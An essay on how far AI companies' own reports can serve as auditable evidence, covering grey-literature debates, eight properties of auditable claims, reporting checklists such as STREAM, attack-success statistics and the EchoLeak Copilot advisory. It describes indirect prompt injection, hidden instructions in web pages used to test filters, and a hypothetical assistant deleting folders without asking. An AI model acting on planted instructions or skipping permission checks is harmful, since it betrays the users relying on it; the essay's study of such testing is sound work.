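# First-party industry reports as evidence about deployed AI systems, and what makes them auditable

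## First-party reports and why they are used as evidence

A first-party report is a document in which an organisation reports on a system that it built, runs or tested itself. Examples include a company's published results from its own safety tests and a post on its engineering blog explaining why its chatbot went down for six hours. A third-party assessment comes from a body that neither built nor runs the system. Most first-party reports are grey literature, which many software researchers define broadly as reports, advisories, white papers and blog posts that appear outside peer-reviewed venues. First-party reports are often the only accounts of AI systems in everyday use, which is a problem because the people who write them usually have a stake in what they say.

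### The systems and the reports

A model is a trained network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. People almost always use a model as part of a deployed system, which also includes the software, tools, permissions and safeguards around it. A safeguard is a control meant to prevent, detect or limit harmful behaviour, such as a classifier that screens requests or a dialog box that asks the user to approve a payment. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, whether in use or in a test. One model can behave quite differently in two harnesses, so a reader of a claim about "the model" should ask which harness the writers used.

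An agent is a deployed system that takes actions as well as answering questions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do next and calls a tool, in a loop over many turns. The paper's running example is a cooking assistant that searches for a recipe, checks the pantry and orders any missing ingredients.

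Because an agent reads web pages, emails and files as it works, an attacker can plant instructions in them. This is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and asks the agent to put the user's commands above the developer's. Two companies that count cases under different definitions will report different numbers from the same traffic. Siu and colleagues object that under older definitions of indirect injection, a recipe that tells a cooking assistant to bake at 350°F could count as an attack, since the instruction comes from outside. They count a case only if the instruction came from a source without authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

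Companies publish several kinds of report on these systems.

| Kind of report | Content | Who writes it | For whom, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security advisory | A vulnerability, the versions affected and the fix | The vendor's security team | Administrators, so that they install the fix |
| Threat report | Cases in which people misused a product | The provider's investigators | Other defenders and the public, as a warning |
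| Postmortem | What happened in a failure, why, and what the operator changed | The engineers who run the system | Customers, who want to know if it will happen again |
| Red-team report | Deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm | Testers on the developer's staff or under contract to it | Developers who must fix the faults, and buyers who want reassurance |
| System card | A new model's tests, risks and safeguards | The model's developer | Customers, regulators and researchers, to justify the release |
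| Usage measurement | Who uses a system, how much and for what | Analysts with access to the traffic | Economists, officials and investors, to show what the product does in the world |

Researchers are seldom the main readers of first-party reports. A security advisory, for example, serves its purpose once administrators know which version to install, and they don't need a count of victims for that.

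### What only the operator can see

Outsiders lean on these documents because the operator alone holds the logs, the configuration and the traffic. The framework by Siu and colleagues gives a precise idea of how much that is. Whether an agent's action at step $t$ is a security breach depends, in their account, on the execution context

$$C_t = (p,\ Tr_{t-1},\ M_t,\ E_t,\ S_{auth,t},\ G)$$

Here $p$ is the user's request, $Tr_{t-1}$ the record of actions and observations so far, $M_t$ the agent's memory, $E_t$ the state of the systems it works on, $S_{auth,t}$ the set of users and processes that have proved their identity, and $G$ the map of who may access what. An agent that deletes a file may be tidying up for its owner or destroying data for an attacker, and the command can be identical in both cases, so only the context distinguishes them. Siu and colleagues wrote this for people who build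 defences, but it also applies to evidence. Someone who knows the file is gone but has none of these six items cannot say whether an attack took place.

Academics can show which attacks are possible by building and attacking their own agent. But they have to learn from the operator how often those attacks happen to paying customers and which safeguards were running at the time.

Surveys of the field often omit the operator's account. For *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) searched four databases for work from January 2021 to April 2026 and narrowed 1,634 records to 116 papers. Chu acknowledges that such a search systematically excludes vendor advisories, red-team reports and talks at the hacker conferences DEF CON and Black Hat. Chu also followed up citations, which added two exceptions: a report by the AI company Anthropic on an espionage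 campaign, and an account of ShadowPrompt, a flaw in a browser extension for Anthropic's assistant Claude.

The omission affects the findings. Chu sorts attacks and defences into a grid of 28 cells, with seven layers of an agent's architecture by four time scales. Seven cells contain no defences, and three of those contain documented attacks. Chu also warns that the 18 defence papers are not an inventory of what companies have deployed. An empty cell therefore means that the search found no published defence, though a vendor may already be using one.

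This dependence is even clearer for attacks. Chu opens with three examples presented as production incidents, but each is a description of what can happen, with no date, company or product. Chu later cites the espionage report and ShadowPrompt as real-world confirmation that attackers are exploiting agents, and the database search would have missed both documents. ShadowPrompt is weaker evidence than this use suggests, because Chu describes it as a vulnerability, which shows that an attack would work but not that anyone suffered one.

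Siu and colleagues ran no experiments. From the start, they drew on academic literature, industry documentation and security advisories. Their references include the entry for a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in the CVE database, a public register of software vulnerabilities. It is hard to tell how much they relied on industry sources, since the only count they give is of 87 papers. An advisory is good evidence for classifying attacks, which is their purpose, because it can show that a class of attack has at least one real example, but it would be poor evidence of how common that class is.

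### The dispute over grey literature

Software engineers were arguing about such sources before agents of this kind came into use. *About the Assessment of Grey Literature in Software Engineering* (De Angelis and Lonetti, 2021) called their role "still controversial". The debate is about whether systematic reviews, which gather the research on a question by a fixed procedure and combine the findings, should include sources such as white papers and blog posts.

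*Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews in software* (Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä, 2017) recommends that reviews include grey literature for many topics. Practitioners constantly produce knowledge that never reaches a journal, and their writing sometimes supplies context about what works, for whom and where. Journals also favour positive results, and unpublished work may correct for that. A later book chapter, *Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research* (Garousi, Felderer and colleagues, 2019), reports that there were about 23 million software developers in 2018 and some 4,000 people actively publishing in the field's major journals, or one for every 5,750 developers.

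Neither text recommends blind trust. Garousi and colleagues tell researchers to cross-check grey sources, and note that the people who review a company's white paper before release are often colleagues its writers know.

The guidelines list seven yes-or-no questions for deciding whether a review needs grey literature, including whether the formal literature lacks evidence, whether context matters to the subject, and whether practitioners write about it a lot. A single yes suggests inclusion. Garousi and colleagues concede that the answer to the context question would be yes for almost any topic in software engineering, so the test excludes very little. They still advise against grey sources for mature academic subjects such as the mathematics of formal methods.

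They also rank sources in tiers by how much is known of the writer's expertise and how strictly the outlet controls what it publishes. White papers and government reports stand in the top tier, blogs and tweets in the bottom one. The ranking fits AI companies badly. A company can put out the same findings as a white paper and as a blog post on the same morning, and they would land at opposite ends of the scale. (The guidelines do allow the content of a source to shift its tier.)

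*What Evidence We Would Miss If We Do Not Use Grey Literature?* (Kamei, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) traced what 384 grey sources contributed to nine reviews that had followed the guidelines. All nine reviews used grey sources to answer at least one research question, and two had questions that only grey sources answered. One review listed 24 types of risk for companies that practise DevOps, which joins software development with operations. Nine types came only from grey sources, eight only from academic ones and seven from both. In a review of how developers structure Android apps, 38 of 42 guidelines came from grey literature. By contrast, a review of the relevance of software research gained nothing new from its grey sources, and Kamei and colleagues suspect this was because academics had written all of them.

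This supports consulting grey literature more than it supports believing it. Kamei and colleagues selected only reviews that already included such sources, and they acknowledge that this choice may bias the result. They also measured what the reviews would lose without grey literature, and some of those lost findings may be wrong. Most of the contributions were recommendations, explanations, classifications and opinions, with little empirical evidence. Tool vendors produced 86 of the sources, and consultants or companies produced another 87.

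Kitchenham, Madeyski and Budgen (2023), in *How Should Software Engineering Secondary Studies Include Grey Material?*, reply that the existing rules for reviews need no major revision. One of their reasons is that the rules have always allowed grey literature as librarians define the term. Since a 2010 conference in Prague, that definition has covered documents good enough for a library or repository to collect and preserve, such as theses, technical reports, preprints and industry white papers. It excludes blogs, tweets and videos, which Kitchenham and colleagues would simply call social media posts.

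A review combines primary studies, which are full reports of research with a question, a method, results and limitations. It doesn't matter where a primary study appeared, but blog posts rarely qualify as one. Kitchenham and colleagues cite a review of test automation by Garousi and Mäntylä, in which two thirds of the 78 sources were grey literature. Only six sources reported empirical evidence, and all six came from the formal literature.

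Readers of a review must also be able to open every source and trace each finding to it. In May 2021 Kitchenham and Madeyski tried 46 web addresses from the same review, published in 2016, and 19 still worked. They recovered 14 more pages through the Wayback Machine, an internet archive, and found one blog that had moved. In *Grey Literature in Software Engineering*, Kamei, Wiese and colleagues (2021) examined 446 reviews, of which 126 used or searched for grey literature. They found that 49% of the grey links were dead. Only seven of the 126 reviews had applied additional criteria to judge the quality of their grey sources.

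The writer may also have an interest in the result. Kitchenham and colleagues note that bloggers may be consultants or tool vendors with something to sell, and may not say so. Their most telling example comes from formal research. In 2001, Boehm and Basili claimed that perspective-based review, a way of inspecting software, catches 35 percent more defects than undirected review. Ciolkowski's 2009 meta-analysis found no clear advantage over other reading techniques. It also found that studies tended to have positive results when they involved an investigator from the first study or reused its materials, and negative results otherwise. A company's tests of its own product always fall into the first group.

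Kitchenham and colleagues think blogs can still be used as evidence. They compare reading a blog to analysing an unstructured interview, and so treat a survey of many blogs as a qualitative study with its own methods. A review should include that survey as one study and keep its findings separate from those of the primary studies. Where the findings disagree, they advise the reviewer to prefer the primary studies and look for something in the context that explains the difference.

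Both camps accept white papers, so they disagree less than they seem to. Kitchenham and colleagues would even accept a blog post if it is likely to stay available and describes a well-conducted empirical study with no formal publication elsewhere. That exception probably covers much more AI work than they had in mind, because AI companies publish substantial experiments on their own websites. Their test still seems right for first-party reports, since whether a report contains a study and whether readers will be able to find it in five years are much more informative than its format.

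### Auditable, audited and true

Kitchenham and colleagues ask for auditable sources, meaning that a reader can trace a review back to the documents behind it. Siu and colleagues similarly invite readers to compare their classifications with the public sources they cite. This lets a reader check whether somebody has read an advisory correctly, but not whether the advisory itself is accurate. For example, a system card can be permanently archived and correctly cited, yet contain a number that nobody outside the company could test.

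"Auditable" needs a stricter sense when applied to a single claim. A claim is auditable if it is worded so that a competent outsider with suitable access could find it false, and audited once such an outsider has checked it. Whether the claim is true is a separate question, though readers often confuse the three.

Suppose a fictional company, Larch, sells a coding assistant and reports, "In March our filter stopped most of the injection attacks on our customers." The claim is true, because the filter stopped 900 of 1,000 attacks. But Larch published no counts, never said what it counted as an attack, and deletes its logs after thirty days. By the summer, no outsider could audit the claim, even with full access to Larch's offices.

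Larch also writes, "Version 3.2 always asks for permission before it deletes a file." Anyone with a licence can test this claim, so it has been auditable since the day Larch published it. That would be true even if the claim were false, for example because the assistant skips the question when the user selects a whole folder. The claim is audited only once somebody tries deleting a folder and records what happens.

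The second sentence looks more reliable than the first because it gives a version number and says "always", but it is the wrong one. Its precise wording exposes Larch to correction. This is useful because a company that expects checks has a reason to be careful, but it is of little use if nobody outside the company has the time or permission to run them. Access matters as much as wording. If Larch had defined an attack, kept its logs and let an auditor in, that auditor could have checked the claim about March too, but nobody else could have. An audit can also miss errors. For example, a tester who deleted files one at a time would have passed version 3.2.

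## What makes a reported claim auditable

Larch's claim about March lacked counts, a definition of an attack and surviving logs. Reports on AI systems have many such gaps, and readers can check for them using the eight properties below, each of which exposes a particular kind of error.

### Eight properties

Suppose Larch reports that its filter blocks 99% of injection attacks. For each property, the table gives a weak wording of that claim and a strong one that fixes only that weakness.

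| Property | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Named object | "Our filter blocks 99% of attacks." | "The filter in version 3.2, on default settings, blocked 99% of attacks in our tests of 2 to 6 March 2026." |
| Stated assumptions | "The filter blocks 99% of attacks by hackers." | "The filter blocked 99% of attacks by testers who could edit a web page that the assistant read, but could not see how the filter responded." |
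| Named method | "Rigorous testing shows that the filter blocks 99% of attacks." | "We hid an instruction in a web page and counted the attack as blocked if the assistant did not act on it. The filter blocked 99%." |
| Counts with denominators | "The filter blocked 99% of attacks." | "The filter blocked 990 of 1,000 attempts, 20 on each of 50 tasks. On 8 tasks, at least one attempt succeeded." |
| Selection rule | "In the tests reported here, the filter blocked 99% of attacks." | "The filter blocked 99% of attacks on the 50 tasks that we chose before testing. We left none out afterwards." |
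| Uncertainty and known gaps | "The filter blocks 99.0% of attacks." | "The filter blocked 99% of attempts (95% interval, calculated across tasks: 98.3% to 99.7%). We did not test instructions hidden in images." |
| Disclosed interests | "Independent experts confirmed that the filter blocks 99% of attacks." | "Birch Security ran the tests and found that the filter blocked 99% of attacks. We paid Birch, read its draft and had the right to cut passages." |
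| Trace to records, with dated corrections | "Our data show that the filter blocks 99% of attacks." | "The filter blocked 990 of 1,000 attempts. We will keep the logs until March 2029. On 9 April 2026 we corrected the figure from 992." |

A named object is an exact statement of what the company tested or observed: the model version, the configuration around it and the dates. Without one, readers apply one system's result to another. A developer may test a near-final model and release a later one, or test with the safeguards off and sell the product with them on. Testing without safeguards is useful because it shows roughly what an attacker could get after bypassing them, but readers have to know which test produced the number, because they can't safely guess. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse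 chemistry or biology, mentions two such tests of OpenAI's o1 model in which the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them.

A claim is easier to audit when the report states whom the testers assumed the attacker or user to be, what that person knows, and how much time and money they have. These details help readers avoid assuming that a result against a weak attacker also holds against a strong one. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example passages for developers to imitate. In one, the attackers are a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A reader worried about a state laboratory can see that the result doesn't cover that kind of attacker. Reports should also describe ordinary users, because an error rate among professional programmers is a poor guide to how beginners will fare.

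A named method is a description of the procedure that is full enough for someone else to repeat it, including what counted as a success and who did the grading. It lets readers see when a number's label doesn't match what the testers measured. The name of a public test may not be enough. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gives results for ProtocolQA, a test made by the research organisation FutureHouse, but OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed this, readers could have compared its score with other published ProtocolQA scores without knowing that the tests differed.

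The grader matters because it is often another model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), an intergovernmental group, describes automated grading as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI systems. But McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which model graders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more favourably.

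A company that reports a count also has to report the denominator, which is the total the count is drawn from, such as all attempts, requests or users. Without it, readers can't tell whether "We blocked two million attacks last year" means nearly all of the attacks or a tenth of them. A percentage needs the total too, since 99% may come from 100 attempts or from 100,000. The company also has to name the unit, because a share of attempts and a share of tasks can be very different.

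The selection rule is the rule that decided which cases, runs or users entered the report. Knowing it helps readers detect cherry-picking, which is hard to spot because every published number may be accurate, even if a company ran twelve tests and published only the best four. Selection can also have innocent reasons. Testers often shorten a long test to save money, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that the choice of questions then affects what the score means. Unusually hard questions set the bar too high, whereas questions about one dangerous skill may make a broad test more relevant.

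Uncertainty is how much a result might change if the testers repeated the work, and known gaps are the cases they know they didn't test. Reporting both lets readers see when someone has treated a chance difference as real or an untested attack as blocked. If Larch's next version blocks 99.3% of attempts, the interval in the table shows that the improvement may be due to chance.

A report has a conflict of interest when anyone who writes it, pays for it or can edit it has a stake in the result. Disclosure shows readers when a report is less independent than it looks. Editing rights deserve as much attention as payment, because a company that can cut a paragraph from an outside tester's report controls what readers learn from it, even if the tester worked for free.

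A published number is easier to audit when readers can trace it to the logs, transcripts or documents it was calculated from, and when dated corrections show what the company later changed. Readers can then tell if a figure can't be reconstructed or a page has been quietly rewritten. EvalEval, a project that collects evaluation results from across the field, invites readers to flag wrong or missing numbers and supply a source, and keeps versioned corrections. A company could do the same on its own website.

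### Four checklists and their gaps

These properties come mostly from existing checklists written for different purposes. The oldest of the four considered here, the *AACODS Checklist* (Tyndall, 2010), is for grey literature of every kind. It has questions under six headings: authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. The reader answers each question with yes, no or a question mark.

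Several of Tyndall's questions bear on auditing. They cover whether the document has a stated method that the writers followed, whether the data collection is explicit, whether the limits are clear, whether there is a date and whether the author's standpoint is plain. Eight of the nine questions under authority instead concern the standing of the author or organisation, for example whether others cite them. A famous laboratory would do well on these eight even if it published a percentage with no denominator. The checklist has no questions about which version of a system the writers examined, how many attempts they made or whether they have corrected anything.

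The right appraisal tool depends on the kind of report. Tyndall writes that unpublished studies should face the same appraisal as published ones, so a company's experiment shouldn't get an easier test because it appeared on a blog. For mixed collections of sources that don't fit a standard study format, Radboud University's *Using Grey Literature in your Research* recommends the AACODS checklist. The guide also separates methodological quality, which is whether a study is technically sound, from reporting quality. Auditability depends mainly on reporting quality, which is whether readers have enough detail to appraise the study.

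The grey literature guidelines by Garousi and colleagues contain a checklist adapted to software engineering. It covers much of the same ground as AACODS, including aims, method, limits and date. It improves on AACODS by including a direct question about vested interests, with the example of a tool comparison by people who work for one of the vendors. It also includes a question about whether the data support the conclusions. Sources can also earn credit for links, shares and comments. This is less helpful to an auditor, because a post can spread widely when an error makes its main number astonishing.

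De Angelis and Lonetti argue that answering such questions with yes or no, or with "agree", "partly agree" or "disagree", hides how unsure the reviewer was. They propose a five-point scale on which reviewers also record their confidence. In their worked example, two reviewers score each source, a source must score above 3 to be included, and a third reviewer joins if agreement falls below 0.85. This is a sensible way to handle questions like "Is the work balanced?", on which careful people differ. Whether a report gives the number of attempts is much easier to judge, so a yes or no is usually enough.

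STREAM is far more specific than either grey literature checklist. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- what the test is meant to detect, and for which threat (3 criteria)
- how the testers built and graded it (9)
- which model they tested, with which safeguards, and how hard they tried to draw out its best performance (3)
- the scores (3)
- how the scores compare with those of people, or with some other reference point (5)
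- what the developer concluded from them (5)

Each criterion has a minimum and a standard for full credit. For example, a developer meets the minimum on test size by giving the number of questions that the model answered. If those came from a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and an account of how the developer chose the subset. On uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit requires the number of runs as well. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report has to satisfy every one before it provides enough for independent scrutiny. (Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests with and without a human comparison, so no single test faces all 28.)

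Under the most demanding criterion, falsification, a developer who concludes that a model is safe to release must state what results would have changed that conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered these conditions beforehand, in public or with a credible outside body. In one example passage, the developer had agreed in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in solving laboratory problems. A higher score would call for more testing. When a developer registers its threshold beforehand, others can notice if it changes the threshold after seeing the score.

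McCaslin and colleagues took comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They also had five people score two real reports with a late draft to see whether different readers would give the same grades, and then clarified the wording. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three model reports from the spring before its publication.

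STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer can earn full marks for a badly designed test by describing it fully, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe. This focus suits auditors, because outsiders need a full description to see that a test was bad. STREAM also counts only what appears in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details in a separate paper. This rule is strict, but it saves readers from searching other documents.

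The standard's omissions matter more for reports on deployed systems. Developers must give the affiliation of graders and their own part in any test they wrote jointly with outsiders, but no criterion requires them to say who paid for the work or who could edit the report. They must explain how they picked questions from a test, but they don't have to list every test they ran, keep logs or date their corrections. The first version covers only question-and-answer and similar benchmark tests in chemistry and biology, though McCaslin and colleagues expect that it would extend easily to other subjects such as cybersecurity.

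*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) gives more attention to corrections. It reviews 68 papers on how developers report evaluations and sorts the problems into reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. It proposes a short card for each model that lists the kinds of input and output tested, the languages tested, and each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. The card also has fields for any outside risk assessment, including who carried it out. Alongside the card, the paper recommends that developers offer a form for challenging claims, name the team that answers, publish deadlines and correct confirmed errors.

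Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in cards for three models from public documents. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found a single safety score of 80.6, averaged over six datasets. The average could hide a serious weakness in any one of them. Alibaba reported that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 119 languages, but its release post didn't make clear which ones it had tested, so Dhar and colleagues had to infer this from the benchmarks. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they recorded 13 scores but couldn't establish the metric or prompting method for any of them. Google's post mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but gave no concrete findings.

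When Dhar and colleagues couldn't tell how a developer had prompted a model, they put the score in the card's "alternative prompting" column. Someone who sees only the finished card will think the developer used alternative prompting, when the method is actually unknown. An "unknown" column would have been better. The format also has no field for the number of questions, the number of runs or a confidence interval, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 80.6 is based on 50 prompts or 5,000. Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary and say that its usefulness still needs testing.

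| Property | AACODS | Garousi and colleagues | STREAM | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named object | Date only | Date, and any particular case | Yes, down to the model version | Model, languages, kinds of input |
| Stated assumptions | No | No | Yes, including the type of attacker | No |
| Named method | In general terms | In general terms | Yes, in detail | Benchmark, metric, prompts |
| Counts with denominators | No | No | Yes | No |
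| Selection rule | Asks if the work is representative | No | For questions, but not for whole tests | No |
| Uncertainty and known gaps | Limits only | Limits only | Yes | No field for either |
| Disclosed interests | Author's standpoint | Vested interests | Affiliations and joint authorship | Name of any outside assessor |
| Trace to records, with dated corrections | References only | References only | Sample questions and answers | Links, and a route to corrections |

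None of the four covers who could edit the report before publication. The grey literature checklists are strongest on the writer and weakest on the numbers, while STREAM is roughly the reverse. An auditor of an AI company's report needs to assess both the writer and the numbers.

### Ten successes in 1,000 attempts

Larch's 99% shows why a claim should state its unit. The testers made 20 attempts on each of 50 tasks, and 10 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. If Larch counts attempts, the attack success rate (the share in which a test attack achieved its goal) is 1%. Many companies and researchers also use the term for the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded, and that number depends on how the 10 successes were spread across the tasks.

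If all 10 fell on the same task, the attackers breached one task in 50, or 2%. If they fell on 10 different tasks, it was 10 in 50, or 20%. In general, with $s$ successes, $k$ attempts per task and $T$ tasks, the share of tasks breached lies between these limits:

$$\frac{\lceil s/k \rceil}{T} \;\le\; \text{share of tasks breached} \;\le\; \frac{\min(s,\,T)}{T}$$

The brackets on the left mean rounding up to a whole task. Larch's strong wording removes the ambiguity by giving the number of breached tasks as 8, which is 16%. Larch could therefore accurately advertise a failure rate of 1% while a competitor with the same filter and results accurately reported 16%.

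Which figure matters depends on the attacker. Someone who gets a single try at a random task succeeds 1% of the time. But an attacker who can plant instructions in many web pages, or keep changing one page, gets many tries. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

What Larch should do next also depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. If all ten came on one task, the attack worked in half the attempts at that task and in none elsewhere in the test, which suggests a specific fault that an engineer could find and fix. One success on each of ten tasks would suggest that the filter fails occasionally on all kinds of tasks.

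McCaslin and colleagues require developers to report the number of questions and the number of runs, which let a reader work out these limits from an overall score. The reader needs results for each task to find the true figure between the limits. McCaslin and colleagues encourage developers to plot the full distribution but don't require it.

### No failures in 300 runs

A perfect record is easy to misread. Suppose Larch runs its assistant 300 times and it never deletes a file without permission. The true failure rate may be zero, but it could be about 1%.

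To see why, let $p$ be the true chance of failure in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

We want the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. By the usual convention, that is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

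$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the assistant completes 300 runs without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 3/300, or 1%, with about 95% confidence. An assistant that really fails 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without a failure with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. If customers run the assistant a million times a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 deletions a day. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, Larch would need 30,000 runs without a failure.

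The rule assumes that runs are independent, and in AI tests they often aren't. Suppose Larch's 300 runs were 30 requests repeated ten times each. If the assistant does much the same thing whenever it gets the same request, Larch has evidence about only 30 cases, and the limit is closer to 10% than 1%. The interval in Larch's strong wording likewise treats the task as the unit, because 20 attempts at one task aren't 20 separate pieces of evidence about the others.

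The runs must also resemble the use the claim describes. The 1% limit applies only to requests like the ones Larch tested. An attacker looks for requests that nobody tested, so no number of clean runs on ordinary requests can set a limit on the failures an attacker will find. The claim "we saw no failures" therefore needs nearly all of the eight properties to be auditable, but companies tend to state it without any of them.

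### Secrets and trusted checkers

Some of this information is dangerous to publish. A full account of how testers beat a filter would let attackers do the same, and a list of known gaps would show them where to start. The filter's design may also be a trade secret. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's industry department, recommends that evaluators document their methods, the configurations they tested and the uncertainty of their results, but withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the validity of the test. Publishing test questions can undermine validity because developers can then train models on them, deliberately or not, which makes later scores hard to trust.

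There is no settled rule for what to publish and what to hold back. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has published notes of a discussion in which participants saw a tension between openness about methods and limiting the spread of worrying capabilities, but did not decide what should be shared.

Still, the need for secrecy justifies withholding much less than companies might like. Knowing that Larch made 1,000 attempts in March, or that it paid Birch, doesn't help anyone attack its filter. Companies can nearly always publish versions, dates, counts, selection rules, intervals and interests. The sensitive material is mostly in the method, the records and the known gaps, and even there a company can cut the dangerous words and leave the rest. In one of the example passages by McCaslin and colleagues, the developer blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps in a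 sample question and answer. But it states how many steps it removed and roughly how long they were, so readers can tell how much is missing, and it gives the question's difficulty, which is in the 54th percentile of the test.

For the rest, the developer can show the details to a trusted checker who attests to them. Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for leaving out sensitive information if its report confirms that an independent party, such as a government AI institute, has received the information and includes a statement from that party. This applies to information such as techniques for bypassing safeguards and sensitive evidence of how thoroughly the testers pushed the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, also accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, though it recommends them only "where appropriate".

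I think the main weakness of this arrangement is the attestation.

 

The attestation "We have seen the details" is a much weaker claim than "we repeated 100 of the runs and got the same results", but readers could mistake either for approval of the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues require a statement relevant to the withheld information, but they don't specify how much checking must support it. An attestation is itself a reported claim, so it should identify the checker, what the checker saw and did, who paid, and whether the developer could edit the statement. Even with a good attestation, the public must rely on the checker's competence and the terms of its access.

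Withholding details as trade secrets calls for more suspicion than withholding attack methods, because the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret and can easily use the label to hide embarrassing results. A company with a real secret can still show it to a checker under a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses, readers should treat the claim as unauditable, whatever the reason.

### Which properties a claim cannot do without

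Every claim needs a named object and a named method, because otherwise there is nothing definite to test. Sometimes these are enough, as with Larch's promise that version 3.2 always asks before it deletes a file. That claim doesn't need a denominator, because one deletion without asking would refute it.

Some kinds of claim have further requirements. A rate needs counts with denominators. A claim about security needs stated assumptions, because a filter that is secure against one attacker can be useless against another. A claim about past events needs records, because the events can't be repeated. A company that generalises from the cases in its report to all of its customers needs to say how it chose those cases, because an auditor could confirm every one and still not know whether they were typical.

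Stated uncertainty, disclosed interests and dated corrections strengthen a claim, but it can be audited without them. With the results for each task, an outsider can calculate the confidence interval that Larch left out, and can find many of the gaps by comparing the method with how people use the product. An auditor with the original logs can catch an error whether or not the company has admitted it. The test of version 3.2 is the same whoever paid for the report, though interests do affect how much a reader should believe before anyone has run that test. Most claims in company reports will never be audited, and for those, knowing who paid and who could edit the report may be more useful to a reader than a confidence interval.

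## Security advisories and threat reports

Security advisories are the most standardised reports that AI companies publish. Most carry a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register, whose rules set out what each record must contain. Threat reports have no shared format. Both cover only what somebody noticed and chose to publish, so readers can't count them to work out how insecure a product is or how often people misuse it.

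### Who fills in each field

The record of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good example because several organisations contributed to it. Copilot answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), they released the details only after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

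CVE Numbering Authorities issue CVE numbers and write the records. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority whose remit best fits a flaw gets the first chance to assign a number. That authority is often the company that makes the product. Microsoft is an authority for its own software, so it wrote most of EchoLeak's record. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page in an online vulnerability database, shows Microsoft's entries separately from those that others added.

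| Field | Entry for EchoLeak | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft |
| Affected versions | Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a dash for the version | Microsoft |
| Weakness class | CWE-74, injection | Microsoft |
| Severity score | 9.3, critical | Microsoft |
| Alternative severity score | 7.5, high | NIST, the US standards institute |
| Known exploitation | None | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
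| Credit | No name, only a link to the finders' web page | The CVE Program added the link |
| Dates | Number reserved 9 April 2025, record published 11 June 2025 | Microsoft and the register |
| Fix | Official fix, in a product that exists only as a hosted service | Microsoft |

The affected version is normally the easiest field to check, because anyone can install an old version of a program and look for the flaw. But Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and nobody outside the company can test Copilot as it was in April 2025. The CVE rules require a record to identify at least one affected product and only recommend that it identify the fixed version.

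The weakness class comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of fault that make software vulnerable. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an August 2025 copy of the record at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists CWE-77, command injection. The current record lists CWE-74, a broader class, and doesn't explain the change. Counts of flaws by class therefore depend on when the records were downloaded. Neither label is CWE-1427, the catalogue's entry for prompt injection.

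The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a few judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst rates the loss of confidentiality ($c$), integrity ($i$) and availability ($a$) as none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56), and combines them:

$$I = 1-(1-c)(1-i)(1-a)$$

The analyst also rates how easy the attack is. Microsoft and NIST agreed that an attacker could act over a network, with no account and no help from the victim, which gives the maximum ease, $E = 3.887$. They also agreed that the loss of confidentiality was high and that availability didn't suffer. NIST saw no loss of integrity and judged that the damage stayed within the security boundary of the vulnerable component. In that case the formula is

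$$6.42\,I + E = 6.42 \times 0.56 + 3.887 \approx 7.48$$

which rounds up to 7.5. Microsoft saw a low loss of integrity, so $I \approx 0.657$, and judged that the damage crossed the boundary. That calls for a different formula:

$$1.08\,\big[\,7.52\,(I-0.029) - 3.25\,(I-0.02)^{15} + E\,\big] \approx 9.29$$

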